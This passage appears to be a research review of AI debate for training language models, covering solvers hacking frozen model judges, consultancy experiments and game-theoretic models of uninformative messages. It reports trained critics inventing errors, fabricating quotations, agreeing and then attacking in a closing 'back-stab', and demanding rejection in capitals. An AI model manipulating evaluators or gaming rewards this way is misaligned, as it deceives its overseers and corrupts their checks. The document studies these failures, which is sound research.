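Another difficulty is that the debate runs trained the solver more gently. The team cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a quarter of its former value to keep two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver. The three solver-only runs differ only in their random seeds, so they don't show what smaller updates would have done without a critic. Smaller updates could delay hacking and might even raise the peak. But accuracy in the debate runs stopped rising at around 40% of training, and matches between earlier and later versions of the players suggest that both had largely stopped improving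 by then. Slower learning alone therefore probably doesn't explain the whole difference, but a solver-only run with the smaller updates would show how much it contributed.

### Training on fewer problems

If hacking relies on errors that recur across problems, it should carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. The team tested this by training on a random fifth of the original training problems. With ground-truth rewards, the solver did better on its training problems, but its reward and accuracy on validation problems got worse, and the gap between training and validation reward widened a lot. With the judge's rewards and no critic, the gap widened only a little.

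Kenton and colleagues conclude that learning to convince a judge, and to hack it, generalises more easily than learning to solve the problems. They add that even a few problems on which hacking works might be enough to spread the habit widely. This agrees with the multiplication example, but the size of the two gaps is an imperfect measure of what the solver learned. A judge that rewards some wrong answers makes any difference in accuracy look smaller. If it accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, a ten-point difference in accuracy becomes a six-point difference in reward. As hacking brings those two acceptance rates closer together, the reward gap shrinks further, regardless of what the solver has learned about mathematics. The team says it does not yet understand why the gap is smaller with a model judge.

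### Two fixes that made things worse

The team also tried to protect the judge without adding a critic. In one version, the judge read two solutions to the same problem and chose the one it considered better, which received a reward of 1 while the other received 0. The solver hacked this judge faster than the ordinary one, although the team had hoped that seeing a correct solution would help the judge recognize a wrong one.

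A judge that must choose between two attempts often can't choose by correctness, because both are right or both are wrong. If 70% of attempts are correct and the two attempts are independent, this happens in 58% of pairs. In practice the share is probably higher, because attempts at an easy problem tend to succeed together and attempts at a hard one tend to fail together. In these cases, the judge often has only its preferences about style to decide by. The paper likewise attributes the faster hacking to preferences unrelated to correctness, though its experiment was preliminary and did not hold any problems back for validation.

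In the other version, the solver had to write its solution as numbered steps of limited length so that the judge could check one small piece at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than in the ordinary solver-only runs and then fell faster. The team speculates that keeping to the format used up capacity the model needed for the mathematics. They did not examine these solutions closely, so it is unclear whether the solver found new tricks or used the old ones within the numbered steps.

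### The lone advocate in 2024

In earlier experiments on one-sided persuasion, called consultancy, a model (the consultant) tries to persuade a judge of an assigned answer, with no opponent present. The assigned answer is correct half the time. Because the consultant cannot change it, these experiments show whether persuasion misleads the judge, but not whether training makes the consultant's answers worse.

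Khan and colleagues used questions about short stories that the consultant could read and the judge could not. They made the consultants more persuasive without training them, by generating up to 32 versions of each argument and having a second model choose the one most likely to convince the judge. The more persuasive the consultants became, the less accurate the judge was, and consultants defending wrong answers gained the most. With strong consultants, model judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 76% when two models debated. Human judges were right 78% of the time with consultants and 88% with debates.

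Part of that result came from the judge's tendency to agree with almost any consultant. Michael (2024) said in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that the model judge in this work believed the consultant about 90% of the time. When half of the consultants are wrong, such a judge can be right at most 60% of the time, even if it never rejects a correct answer. This tendency to agree also explains why wrong consultants gained more from better arguments. The judge already believed nearly all the right consultants, so they had little left to gain.

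*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar weakness in two other untrained judges, GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B, on claims about Covid and climate. Both became more accurate when a lone adviser was right and much less accurate when the adviser was wrong. Their accuracy was steadier when they read a debate, although GPT-4o was still influenced by who spoke first.

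Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, tried to remove this weakness before training the consultants. Before fine-tuning, their judge, GPT-4-Turbo, sided with the consultant 72% of the time. They fine-tuned it on human verdicts from earlier experiments so that its confidence would reflect the consultant's 50% chance of being right, and then kept it fixed. They used a form of direct preference optimisation to train an 8-billion-parameter model to persuade this judge. The model writes two speeches for the same side, and training raises the probability of the speech that leaves the judge more confident in that side, relative to the other speech.

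The retrained judge accepted fewer of the consultants' claims, only 36% at first. Training the consultants raised this to about half (the paper gives 50% in one place and 52% in another). The judge's accuracy did not improve, so consultants defending wrong answers must have gained about as much from training as those defending correct ones. When the team trained the model to debate instead, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points.

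The consultants still learned habits that worked on this particular judge, even after its general tendency to agree was corrected. By the end of training, they quoted 70% fewer words from the story than at the start, a barely significant trend, while debaters quoted 96% more. By then, 98% of the quoted material in the consultants' second speech repeated the first. The team also tested successive versions of both models on GPT-4o, a judge that neither had trained against. The correlation between win rates with the two judges was 0.98 for the debaters and 0.51 for the consultants.

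Arnesen and colleagues also tested where debate's advantage came from. Averaged over training, the judge was right 68% of the time with one consultant and 77% with a debate. It was right 75% of the time when it read two consultants who defended different answers without seeing each other's speeches. Most of the advantage therefore came from seeing both cases, and very little from rebuttal. This is compatible with the 2026 finding that showing the judge two solutions made hacking worse. The consultants had trained alone and were paired only when the judge was tested, and one of them always defended the correct answer, whereas two attempts by the same solver can both be wrong.

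## How a critic learns to exploit the judge

In the debate runs of Kenton and colleagues, a critic kept the solver from hacking the judge, but the critic's reward came from the same frozen judge. The critic was therefore rewarded for any behavior that made the judge reject correct answers, and it had the whole training run to learn one.

### What the critic stands to gain

The critic's reward is 1 − *r*, the share of the judge's votes that reject the solver's answer, whether or not that answer is right. If the judge never made mistakes, the critic's average reward would equal the solver's error rate. Against a solver that gets 90% of questions right, a critic that exposed every real error would therefore average 0.1, and it could get more only by having correct answers rejected. As the solver improves, the critic can gain less from honest criticism and more from misleading the judge.

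An example with four critiques of one correct solution shows how training can make a critic less honest. Two critiques concede that the solution is right, and each gets a reward of 0.1 because one or two of the judge's votes still call it wrong. The other two invent an error, which half of the judge's votes accept, and each gets 0.5. The average reward is 0.3, so the training update makes inventing errors more likely and conceding less likely. Kenton and colleagues saw this kind of shift in their critic, which often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end.

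The critic also sees the finished answer before it writes anything. In their post, Kenton and colleagues call this a clear advantage, because the critic can fit its objection to the solution, while the solver has to write something that will survive any objection. Suppose each false objection has a 10% chance of persuading the judge, independently of the others. If the critic privately considers twenty, there is an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) that at least one would work, and the critic then only has to recognise which one. These experiments set no limit on the length of the critic's private reasoning.

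The critic also has an advantage if it speaks last, because nobody can answer its final accusation. In the simplest form of the game, the judge votes right after reading the critique. Debates do not have to run in this order, and Arnesen and colleagues had their debaters write at the same time, so neither saw the other's current speech.

### The critic that agreed before it attacked

Wells, Velja, Feng and Pfau (2026), whose experiments Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work, saw a critic benefit from this position. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open-weight model, as both solver and critic on the harder questions (levels 4 and 5) of MATH, a public set of competition problems. The judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They repeated the experiment with a stronger judge, the same Qwen model they were training.

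Wells's team compared four sources of reward: reference answers, the judge alone, the judge after one critique, and the judge after a critique, a rebuttal by the solver and a closing statement by the critic. The results come from a single random seed. With the Llama judge, both kinds of debate raised the solver's accuracy on held-out questions more than the judge alone did, but less than reference answers did. With the Qwen judge, the four runs were hard to tell apart, which fits the team's observation that this judge classified answers almost perfectly at the start of training.

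In the four-turn debates with the Llama judge, the share of verdicts that matched the truth fell sharply after about the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct answers. With the Qwen judge, rejections of correct answers rose more slowly and less far. The solver's accuracy kept rising in both cases, so that measure alone would not have revealed the problem.

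The transcripts showed that the critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotive language, whatever its merits. It repeatedly said that the solution was incomplete or fell short of a full proof, although MATH questions ask for an answer, not a proof. The team calls this a spurious critique.

In the four-turn debates, the critic also learned to hide its attack until its closing statement. It first agreed that the solution appeared correct, then declared the same solution incorrect after the solver's rebuttal. The team calls this a back-stab. The early agreement leaves the solver with nothing to rebut, and the accusation comes when the solver has no turns left. A careful judge, who could see both messages, could have held the contradiction against the critic, but the Llama judge seemed to be swayed by the critic's language.

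Wells's team mainly blames the rules of the game. The critic always gains from a rejection, gains nothing from honesty, and has the last word in both kinds of debate. The same behaviour appeared with both judges, which supports this explanation. The team has ideas for closing these particular gaps, but doesn't know whether that would lead to a sound protocol or only to subtler failures.

Kenton and colleagues point to a different cause, which is that the Qwen model could already solve most of these problems before training. They think this is why Wells's team had to handicap it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. The two explanations are compatible. If most answers are correct from the start, the critic has few real errors to find, and because it always gains when an answer is rejected, it has an incentive to claim errors that aren't there.

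The accuracy results call for some caution. They come from one seed, the team had worked harder on the debate prompts than on the judge-only prompts, and it had not yet run a comparison with a critic that stays fixed. These limitations cast little doubt on the critic's behaviour, which is plain in the transcripts.

### Why accuracy can rise while the judge is misled

A solver can keep improving while the judge rejects more of its correct answers, because the training algorithm compares the rewards of different attempts and ignores their overall level. Wells's team ran eight debates on each question and subtracted the average solver reward from each solver's reward to get its advantage. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

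The table gives an illustration with made-up rewards for four attempts at one question, two of them correct and two wrong.

| What the critic does | Correct attempts | Wrong attempts | Average | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criticises mildly | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.2 and −0.2 |
| Attacks every answer | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3 | +0.2 and −0.2 |
| Attacks more effectively | 0.2, 0.2 | 0, 0 | 0.1 | +0.1 and −0.1 |
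| Wins every time | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 |

In the first two rows, the critic has taken 0.4 from every attempt, and the solver learns exactly as much as before. In the third row, the wrong answers already have the minimum reward, so further attacks reduce only the reward for correct ones, and the signal halves. In the last row, correct and wrong answers get the same reward, so the solver learns nothing from the judge.

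The same reasoning works for any mix of answers. Let *c* be the fraction of attempts that are correct, *s* the average reward of a correct attempt and *f* the average reward of a wrong one. The average over all attempts is *cs* + (1 − *c*)*f*. Subtracting it gives

advantage of a correct attempt = (1 − *c*)(*s* − *f*),

advantage of a wrong attempt = −*c*(*s* − *f*).

What the solver learns about correctness therefore depends on the gap *s* − *f*, not on how often the judge is right. The judge is right in a fraction *cs* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *f*) of its votes. If 80% of attempts are correct, moving from the first row of the table to the second lowers that fraction from 82% to 58%, because the judge rejects half of the correct answers instead of a tenth, but the gap stays at 0.4. This matches the pattern Wells's team saw, although it is only one possible explanation of their runs.

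*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about experiments with untrained debaters, argues that of the judge's errors, accepting wrong answers matters most for training, because it teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable. In the formula, accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones affect the average gap equally, since raising *f* by 0.1 shrinks it as much as lowering *s* by 0.1. But the post is right about solvers that hack. If a trick makes the judge accept a wrong answer more readily than a plain correct one, training favours the wrong answer. Uniform false rejection can at most remove the signal, and a critic could reverse it only by getting correct answers rejected more often than wrong ones.

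The solver's training signal fades well before the critic wins every time. If the judge accepts an answer only 2% of the time and votes once on each attempt, it rejects all eight attempts at 85% of questions (0.98⁸), and the solver learns nothing from those questions. Averaging eight votes per attempt, as Kenton's team did, would lower this share to 27% if the votes were independent. Even then, most of the remaining differences between attempts would be due to chance.

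### Limits on the critic's length

Kenton and colleagues came close to this extreme in preliminary runs that let the critic write as much as it liked. The critiques grew much longer, the judge tended to favour longer text, and the critic soon won on almost every problem. According to their post, the solver's accuracy collapsed.

A missing signal explains why accuracy would stop rising, but not why it would collapse. One possible reason is that the solver and the critic share weights. When all attempts at a question earn the same reward, the solver's half of the batch doesn't change the model, but the critic's half still does as long as some critiques score higher than others. Another possible reason is that the judge accepts the few answers it still accepts for something other than their correctness. The preliminary runs do not show which of these, if either, caused the collapse.

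To fix this, Kenton's team limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. The prompt stated the limit, and the critic lost reward in proportion to any excess. The solver's solutions and both players' private reasoning had no limit. All three limits stabilised training and led to similar peak accuracy. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive, used bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the game, but the solver's accuracy held. The team did not test limits above 150 words, so it is unclear how long critiques can be before training breaks down.

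A short critique can be enough when the error is in one place. In one debate under the 100-word limit, the solver had to minimise an expression in three positive numbers, which it treated as the roots of a cubic equation. It found a lower bound for their sum and assumed that the sum could reach it. The critic replied that at this value the equation has only one real root, so no such three numbers exist. The objection was correct, and the judge rejected the answer.

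Other errors take longer to explain. An argument might overlook a case that matters only because of something established a page earlier, and a judge that can't solve the problem alone may need the critic to spell out the connection. Kenton's team acknowledges that a limit can stop the critic from explaining a subtle error clearly enough for the judge to follow. The solver then earns reward for a flawed solution. A tight limit may therefore protect the solver's signal from a dishonest critic but also make it easier for the solver to hide errors from an honest one.

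The limits also did not change the critic's incentive to persuade the judge. Even in the runs with limits, Kenton and colleagues found critiques that combined attempts to identify real mistakes with demands, in bold and capital letters, that the judge reject a solution for its "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". They describe the demands as apparent judge hacking and count this among the main drawbacks of their method.

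### Instructions to be honest

Kenton and colleagues tested whether a prompt could keep the critic honest, which might have made the limits unnecessary. In one prompt, they called the critic an "Honest Broker", told it that its first duty was to the truth, and asked it to confirm any correct solution. In the other, they asked for the strongest possible evidence against the solution. If the critic found no error, it was to point the judge to the part most worth checking without saying that it had found none. Both critics behaved the same way by the end of training because they received the same reward, 1 − *r*. Wells's team also included a note about seeking the truth in its debaters' prompts, but its critic still learned to attack everything.

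The trained critics in Kenton's runs relied on two kinds of objection. Some pointed to steps the solver had skipped or claims it had not justified, and these often convinced the judge. Others quibbled with the wording of the problem, for example by asking whether its numbers had to be real or could be complex. These quibbles rarely won a majority of the votes but sometimes won a few. The reward is the average of eight votes, so each vote adds 0.125. A critic that concedes gives up the chance of winning any, so quibbling brings more reward on average than conceding, even when it almost never wins a majority.

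One published transcript shows a bluff that failed. The solver has to find when log₂ *x*, 1 + log₄ *x* and log₈ 4*x* form a geometric sequence, and correctly answers 64 and 1/4. It also checks that *x* = 1 doesn't work. The critic announces a "single, outcome-changing error", a phrase taken from its prompt, and claims that this check contradicts the rest of the solution. The judge goes through the algebra, finds no contradiction and accepts the answer. The critic did not raise the one arguable point, which is that the three terms are −2, 0 and 0 when *x* is 1/4, and some definitions would not count that as a geometric sequence.

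Bluffing worked better on the judge that Kenton's team had deliberately weakened, which was easily swayed. Against this judge, the critic routinely made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. Its valid objections were nearly always about copying mistakes.

When the solver had the last word, with a rebuttal after the critique, the weakened judge's verdicts matched the truth more closely than with the critique alone, and the solver came close to the accuracy it reached with the ordinary judge and no rebuttal. The rebuttals were hardly more restrained than the critiques, and used capitals, bold type and accusations against the critic. In preliminary runs with the ordinary judge, a rebuttal brought no advantage. Wells's four-turn debates also contained a rebuttal, but the critic spoke again after it. The two experiments differ in too many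 ways to isolate the effect of the last word, but both suggest that a rebuttal is of little use if the critic can save its attack until after the rebuttal.

Part of the difficulty is that the judge may be hard to convince of the truth. Kenton's team trained the critic separately, using reference answers and solutions from a fixed model. When rewarded for classifying solutions correctly, the critic learned to do so reasonably well. When rewarded for bringing the frozen judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The team suspects that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from or that its verdict was too hard to change. A critic that can tell an answer is correct may therefore earn more reward by raising a false objection than by helping the judge reach the right verdict.

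Experiments with untrained models also suggest that the judge is part of the problem. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested five pairings of models and tasks, using programming problems and visual puzzles. Debate raised the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers, by 7 to 16 percentage points in three pairings, and didn't help in the other two. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's position instead of summarising it. The critic in Wells's debates probably met the first condition, since it came from a much stronger model than the Llama judge, but training rewarded it for language that made the judge less likely to check its claims.

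### Whether a dishonest critic matters

Kenton and colleagues can accept a critic that lies because they keep only the solver's first answer after training. They say a strong critic makes the game conservative, since the solver must present an overwhelmingly convincing solution to earn its reward. Wells's team also says a dishonest critic is arguably acceptable if only the solver's answers matter, though it regards the judge hacking as possibly its most important finding.

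An experiment by Kenton and colleagues gives some support to this position, showing that a solver can learn mathematics, at least for a while, from a judge that its critic is deceiving. They used the weakened judge and explicitly told the critic to bring it to the wrong verdict. Early in training, the critic's arguments were vague and often missed obvious mistakes. Later it invented arithmetic errors, and the judge became less reliable than in ordinary debate. Yet the solver, which had also started with instructions to answer wrongly, reached roughly the same peak accuracy as in debates with ordinary prompts.

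How long this lasts depends on the gap between the rewards for correct and wrong answers, which can be measured only if the correct answers are known. Both teams could measure it because they used mathematics. Debate is meant for tasks that have no reference answers, and there a falling solver reward could mean that the critic is finding more real errors or that it is getting better at bluffing. It would be hard to tell a critic whose lies are harmless from one that is about to eliminate the reward signal.

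The argument also assumes that the critic's training affects only the critic. In Kenton's runs, the two players share their weights, so the model that gives the final answers has also been rewarded for getting answers rejected, with false claims if necessary. The team worries that rewarding a model for getting round users' intentions could create a general habit, and the same worry applies equally to rewarding it for making up quotations. The solver's final answers stayed accurate, but accuracy in mathematics doesn't show that the model is honest elsewhere. Giving the two players separate weights would prevent the critic's training from affecting the solver, but would double the memory needed for the weights.

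It may also be possible to leave the critic untrained. The research group Arcadia Alignment studied this in 2026 by selecting among sampled arguments instead of updating weights. For each of 28 questions in programming, formal proof and visual puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker judge scored every combination. The group then calculated how accurate the solver would be if it chose the best of several solutions, either against a typical critique or against the most damaging of ten. Adding a critic usually made the solver more accurate than choosing by the judge's score alone, but using the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference.

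That result would make the critic's dishonesty avoidable, but Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in preliminary training runs. With fixed critics, debate did no better than the judge alone and sometimes worse, so they consider it essential to train the critic along with the solver. As Arcadia notes, its own method cannot settle the question. The method picks the best argument separately for each question, so it cannot show whether either player would learn a trick that works on all of them. A fixed critic might do well against the best of ten or twenty solutions but fail against a solver that has learned over a whole training run how to get past it.

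## How debate becomes uninformative

The critic that Wells's team trained condemned right and wrong solutions alike, so the judge could no longer learn anything from its condemnations. Messages can also become uninformative without benefiting any player, and the players may then find it hard to make them informative again. Game theorists described the basic mechanism in the 1980s, in models of advice that nobody can check.

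### Babbling

Cheap talk is communication that carries no direct penalty, commits nobody to anything and cannot be verified. In the model of Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982), a speaker observes a fact and sends a message to a listener, who reads it and acts. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) uses a version in which the listener picks a number *y* and loses (*y* − *x*)², where *x* is the fact. The speaker loses (*y* − *x* − *b*)², where *b* is how far above *x* the speaker wants *y* to be.

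The problem can arise with only two states. Let *x* be 1 if a solver's answer is correct and 0 if not, and suppose half of the answers are correct. The listener's *y* is then a probability, and its loss is the Brier score. Suppose also that *b* is 0, so both sides want the listener to be right, but the speaker tosses a coin to decide whether to write "correct" or "wrong". The listener does best to ignore the message and report 0.5, which gives each of them a loss of 0.25.

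If only the speaker starts telling the truth, the listener still states 0.5. If only the listener starts believing the messages, it states 1 or 0, is wrong half the time, and loses 0.5 on average. Neither gains by changing alone, although both would lose nothing if they changed together. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium, and *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (2023) notes that revealing no information is always an equilibrium of such a game. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the idea in reinforcement learning terms as a channel that the agents ignore.

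When the speaker's and listener's interests differ enough, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which messages carry no information. The size of this difference is *b*. If the answer is wrong and the listener believes whatever the speaker says, the speaker loses *b*² by admitting the error and (1 − *b*)² by writing "correct". Lying is better once *b* exceeds 0.5, so the two-state game then has no informative equilibrium. A solver that wants its answer accepted whether or not it is correct corresponds to a *b* of at least 1.

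### Whether learners stay there

Learners may not settle into an equilibrium even when one exists. Calvano's team analysed a speaker that learns by Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a running estimate of the reward for sending each message in each state. The listener knows the speaker's current strategy and always gives the best response to it. When the speaker and listener want the same thing, the speaker moves away from babbling even if its messages start out completely uninformative. Any accidental link between message and truth changes what the listener does, and the speaker is rewarded for strengthening that link. In the baseline case, every stable outcome delivers at least 98% of the benefit of full honesty.

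The result falls short of 100% because the speaker keeps experimenting. Since some messages are random, the listener discounts them all slightly. The speaker learns to exaggerate in response, and states near each extreme end up sharing a message.

Calvano and colleagues found no stable outcome when the speaker's and listener's interests conflicted. In their simulations, the speaker used one message for all high states and constantly inflated its reports of the lower ones, while the listener kept adjusting. The shifting language was still informative, and both sides did better than in the best equilibrium of Crawford and Sobel's model.

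These results are encouraging for debate, but they depend on a listener that adapts immediately. They also come from a single speaker choosing from a short list of messages, a much simpler setting than language models writing arguments.

When both sides learn separately and informing reduces the sender's reward, they can remain stuck in uninformative play. In a small game from *Communicating via Markov Decision Processes* (2021), a sender has to convey one of two equally likely messages by choosing among actions with rewards of 4, 3 and 0. The receiver gets a reward of ζ for guessing the message correctly. If the sender always takes the action worth 4, it conveys nothing, and the expected total reward is 4 + ζ/2. If it takes the action worth 3 for one message and the action worth 4 for the other, the receiver can always guess correctly, and the expected total is 3.5 + ζ.

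With ζ = 10, informing is better, at 13.5 against 9. But a sender that starts informing while the receiver is still guessing loses 0.5 on average. A critic could face the same obstacle if a specific objection takes more words than a vague one, the rules penalise length, and the judge has not yet learned to use specific objections.

### Opponents, checks and frozen judges

Debate adds a second speaker who wants the opposite verdict, but opposition alone doesn't make the messages informative. Suppose the judge has a rule that turns the players' messages into a probability of acceptance, and both players can send any message whether the answer is right or wrong. The solver tries to raise this probability and the critic tries to lower it. Since neither the available messages nor the rewards depend on the truth, the players face the same game whether the answer is correct or wrong. This zero-sum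 game has one value under optimal play, so the judge accepts correct and wrong answers equally often.

Rivalry can be informative when the speakers compete to be believed instead of each wanting a fixed verdict. In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026), an expert and a quack speak at the same time, and a judge chooses between them. In one equilibrium, the expert reports the truth and the quack reports a random value. The paper proves that no other equilibrium gives the judge a higher payoff, even if the two debate in a more elaborate format.

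In a debate between solver and critic, the information has to come from something the judge or an oracle can check. Suppose again that half of the answers are correct. When an answer is wrong, the critic finds the faulty line 80% of the time, and an oracle confirms it. When the answer is correct, no objection survives the check. A confirmed objection therefore shows that the answer is wrong. Even a vague complaint is informative, because the critic would have named a faulty line if it had found one. Out of 100 debates, 60 contain only a vague complaint, and in 50 of those the answer is correct. After such a complaint, the judge should state a probability of 0.83 that the answer is correct, and its average Brier score across all debates drops from 0.25 to 0.083.

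Babbling is no longer an equilibrium here, provided the rules require the judge to follow the oracle, because a critic that has found the flawed line wins by naming it, whatever anyone else does. This protection depends on the critic's ability to find the line, which is why obfuscated arguments matter so much.

In a babbling equilibrium, the listener ignores the speaker because it has learned that the messages carry no information. A frozen judge cannot learn this. Suppose that without a critic it would accept 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, and that the words "catastrophic blunder" lower both rates by 30 percentage points. If the critic writes these words under every answer, they carry no information. A judge that could adapt would return to 80% and 40%, but the frozen judge stays at 50% and 10%. The critic still benefits from messages that are as uninformative as babbling,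 so the same behaviour is also judge hacking.

Training against a frozen judge can produce genuine babbling only where the judge votes the same way whatever the players currently try, because neither player is then rewarded for writing anything better. Otherwise, some message will usually change the verdict, and training will find that message whether or not it is true. A frozen judge therefore makes exploitation more likely and babbling less likely than a judge that keeps learning.

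### Who commits first

A judge that learns may end up ignoring the other player, depending on how the game is set up. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) analyzes this for a game with one prover and one verifier. The verifier is rewarded for answering a yes-or-no question correctly. The prover sends it one message and is rewarded when the verifier answers "yes", whether or not that is correct. Their interests therefore align when the correct answer is "yes" and conflict when it is "no".

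A good protocol is complete, meaning some prover can convince the verifier of every true "yes", and sound, meaning no prover can convince it of a false one. The team assumed that such a protocol exists and asked whether equilibrium play would lead to it. The answer depends on who fixes a strategy first and on when the question appears, which gives eight possible orders.

| Order | Can the verifier end up ignoring the prover? | Name of the failure |
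|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once, then the question appears | Yes, although good protocols are equilibria too | Coordination problem |
| The verifier chooses first, and the question appears later (two orders) | No, every equilibrium is a good protocol | None |
| The prover chooses first, then the verifier, then the question appears | Yes, because the prover prefers to send nothing useful | Flood-the-zone |
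| The question appears before the verifier chooses (four orders) | Yes, because the verifier can fix the right answer to that one question | Trivial verifier |

The coordination problem is the same problem as babbling. A verifier that commits to its strategy first avoids it because it can predict how the prover will respond. If the verifier commits to checking proofs, the prover's best response is to send valid ones, so the verifier would lose accuracy by ignoring the prover's messages.

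Flood-the-zone comes from the reward formula. The prover's loss is −log *v*, where *v* is the probability the verifier gives to "yes". Suppose half of the correct answers are "yes". A prover whose messages reveal the truth has an infinite loss on every "no", because *v* is then 0. A prover that always sends the same message keeps *v* at 0.5 and loses only one bit per question, so the loss favors uninformative messages. If the reward were *v* itself, it would favor neither strategy, because a calibrated verifier's average *v* is 0.5 however much the messages reveal. Kenton's team used a reward of this second kind, the average of the judge's votes.

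The difference between committing first and choosing at the same time also shows up in gradient descent. In a toy task, the prover sees a bit *x* and may send a "1" only if *x* is 1, a "0" only if *x* is 0, and a blank at any time. Let *a* be the probability that it sends "1" when it can, *c* the probability that it sends "0" when it can, and λ the strength of a term that keeps the verifier from becoming too certain. Define

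*t* = (1 − *c*) / (1 − *a* + λ(2 − *a* − *c*)).

If the prover treats the verifier as fixed, the slope of its loss with respect to *a* is −ln(1 + *t*). This is negative, so *a* rises to 1 and the prover proves every true claim. If the prover accounts for the verifier's reaction, the slope is *t* − ln(1 + *t*), which is positive, so *a* falls to 0. The sign changes because sending "1" more often on true claims makes a blank stronger evidence that the claim is false. Under the logarithmic loss, this effect raises the prover's loss by more than the additional proofs lower it.

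In the proof that honest play wins in the first case, the verifier learns much faster than the prover. Making the prover the leader is therefore harmful because the prover anticipates the verifier's reaction and is penalized for revealing bad news, not because the verifier updates frequently. Prover–estimator debate also makes the prover the leader, but it rewards the prover for correcting probabilities, so this theorem does not apply to it.

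### Testing a learned protocol

Anil and colleagues also trained small networks on 10 × 10 pixel images, each containing a plus sign in one of two colours. The verifier could look at only part of an image, and the prover, which always argued that the plus was blue, could suggest where to look. The prover learned to send the position of the blue plus if there was one, and otherwise the position of the most convincing patch. The verifier learned to look there and reject patches without a blue plus.

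High accuracy during training would not have established this, because a verifier can also be accurate when the prover has a "tell", an accidental feature of its messages that correlates with the right answer. To rule this out, the team froze the verifier and trained the prover further, then also optimised the messages directly. The verifier accepted every true claim in both tests. It rejected every false claim from the stronger prover and 99% of those backed by optimised messages. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted every claim, true or false. The prover's messages had been perfectly informative during training, so the verifier had learned to accept them without checking. These figures come from the best checkpoint of the best of four random seeds, so they show that such training can produce these results but not how often it does.

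The practical danger was that the verifier would start ignoring the prover's messages early in training, while they were still close to random. Anil's team found that updating the verifier several times per prover update helped prevent this. Pretraining the prover to solve the task also helped, because its first messages were then somewhat related to the right answer. The team says neither measure was essential, and pretraining the prover until it stopped improving made matters worse.

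### Equilibrium does not certify a proof

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) show in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that a developer who lets the verifier lead and trains until nothing changes can conclude that the resulting protocol is trustworthy only by assuming that a verifier can avoid errors altogether. If the verifier must never risk accepting a false claim, proof systems cover only NP, the problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that are quick to check. Interactive proofs can go beyond NP because they tolerate a small risk of this error.

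They call a proof system valid if ε<sub>c</sub> + ε<sub>s</sub> is less than 1. Here ε<sub>c</sub> is the largest chance that the verifier rejects a true claim under the intended prover, and ε<sub>s</sub> is the largest chance that it accepts a false claim under any prover. They then give a game in which being a verifier-led equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for validity.

The input is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the claim to be proved is that it is odd. The prover has three strategies:

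| Input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy A sends | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Strategy B sends | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Strategy C sends | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The verifier mixes three rules: accept messages 1 and 2, accept messages 0 and 1, or accept everything. Suppose it uses the first rule with probability 5/8 and the second with probability 3/8. With strategy A, both odd inputs produce message 1, which the verifier always accepts, so ε<sub>c</sub> is 0. The worst a prover can do is send 2 on input 2, which the verifier accepts with probability 5/8. Adding this to ε<sub>c</sub> gives 5/8, so the system is valid. But it is not an equilibrium, because the prover can raise the probability of acceptance on input 2 from 3/8 to 5/8 by switching from A to B.

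The damage in this direction is limited, since the verifier's bound of 5/8 already covers the prover's new strategy. The other direction is more worrying because training could then settle on an invalid system. Hammond and Adam-Day argue that if input 3 is much more common than the others, the verifier will choose whatever gets that input right, even if it becomes unreliable on the rest. Their printed example has a gap, because it relies on the prover using strategy C when strategy B would serve the prover better on input 3. The underlying point is still reasonable, because training minimises an average loss, whereas validity depends on the worst case. They recover the link between equilibrium and validity in a protocol with several rounds of messages, using approximate equilibria and worst-case losses.

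### A calibrated estimator that knows nothing

In prover–estimator debate, uninformative play can hide behind good calibration. The Brier score separates into three parts that make this visible. Group an estimator's claims by the probability it gave them. Let *w*ₖ be the share of claims in group *k*, *f*ₖ the probability stated for them, *o*ₖ the fraction of them that are true, and *o* the fraction of all claims that are true. Then

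Brier score = Σ *w*ₖ(*f*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² − Σ *w*ₖ(*o*ₖ − *o*)² + *o*(1 − *o*).

The first term, reliability, measures calibration error, so lower is better. The second is resolution, where higher is better. The third, uncertainty, depends only on the claims.

| What the estimator states | True claims | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
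| 0.9 or 0.1 equally often, with matching frequencies | 50% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 1 or 0 for the same two groups | 50% | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Always 0.9 | 90% | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The overconfident estimator in the third row is worse calibrated than the one in the first row, but far more useful. Anyone with a sample of known answers could remove its calibration error by replacing its 1s and 0s with 0.9 and 0.1. Relabelling cannot help an estimator that gives every claim the same number.

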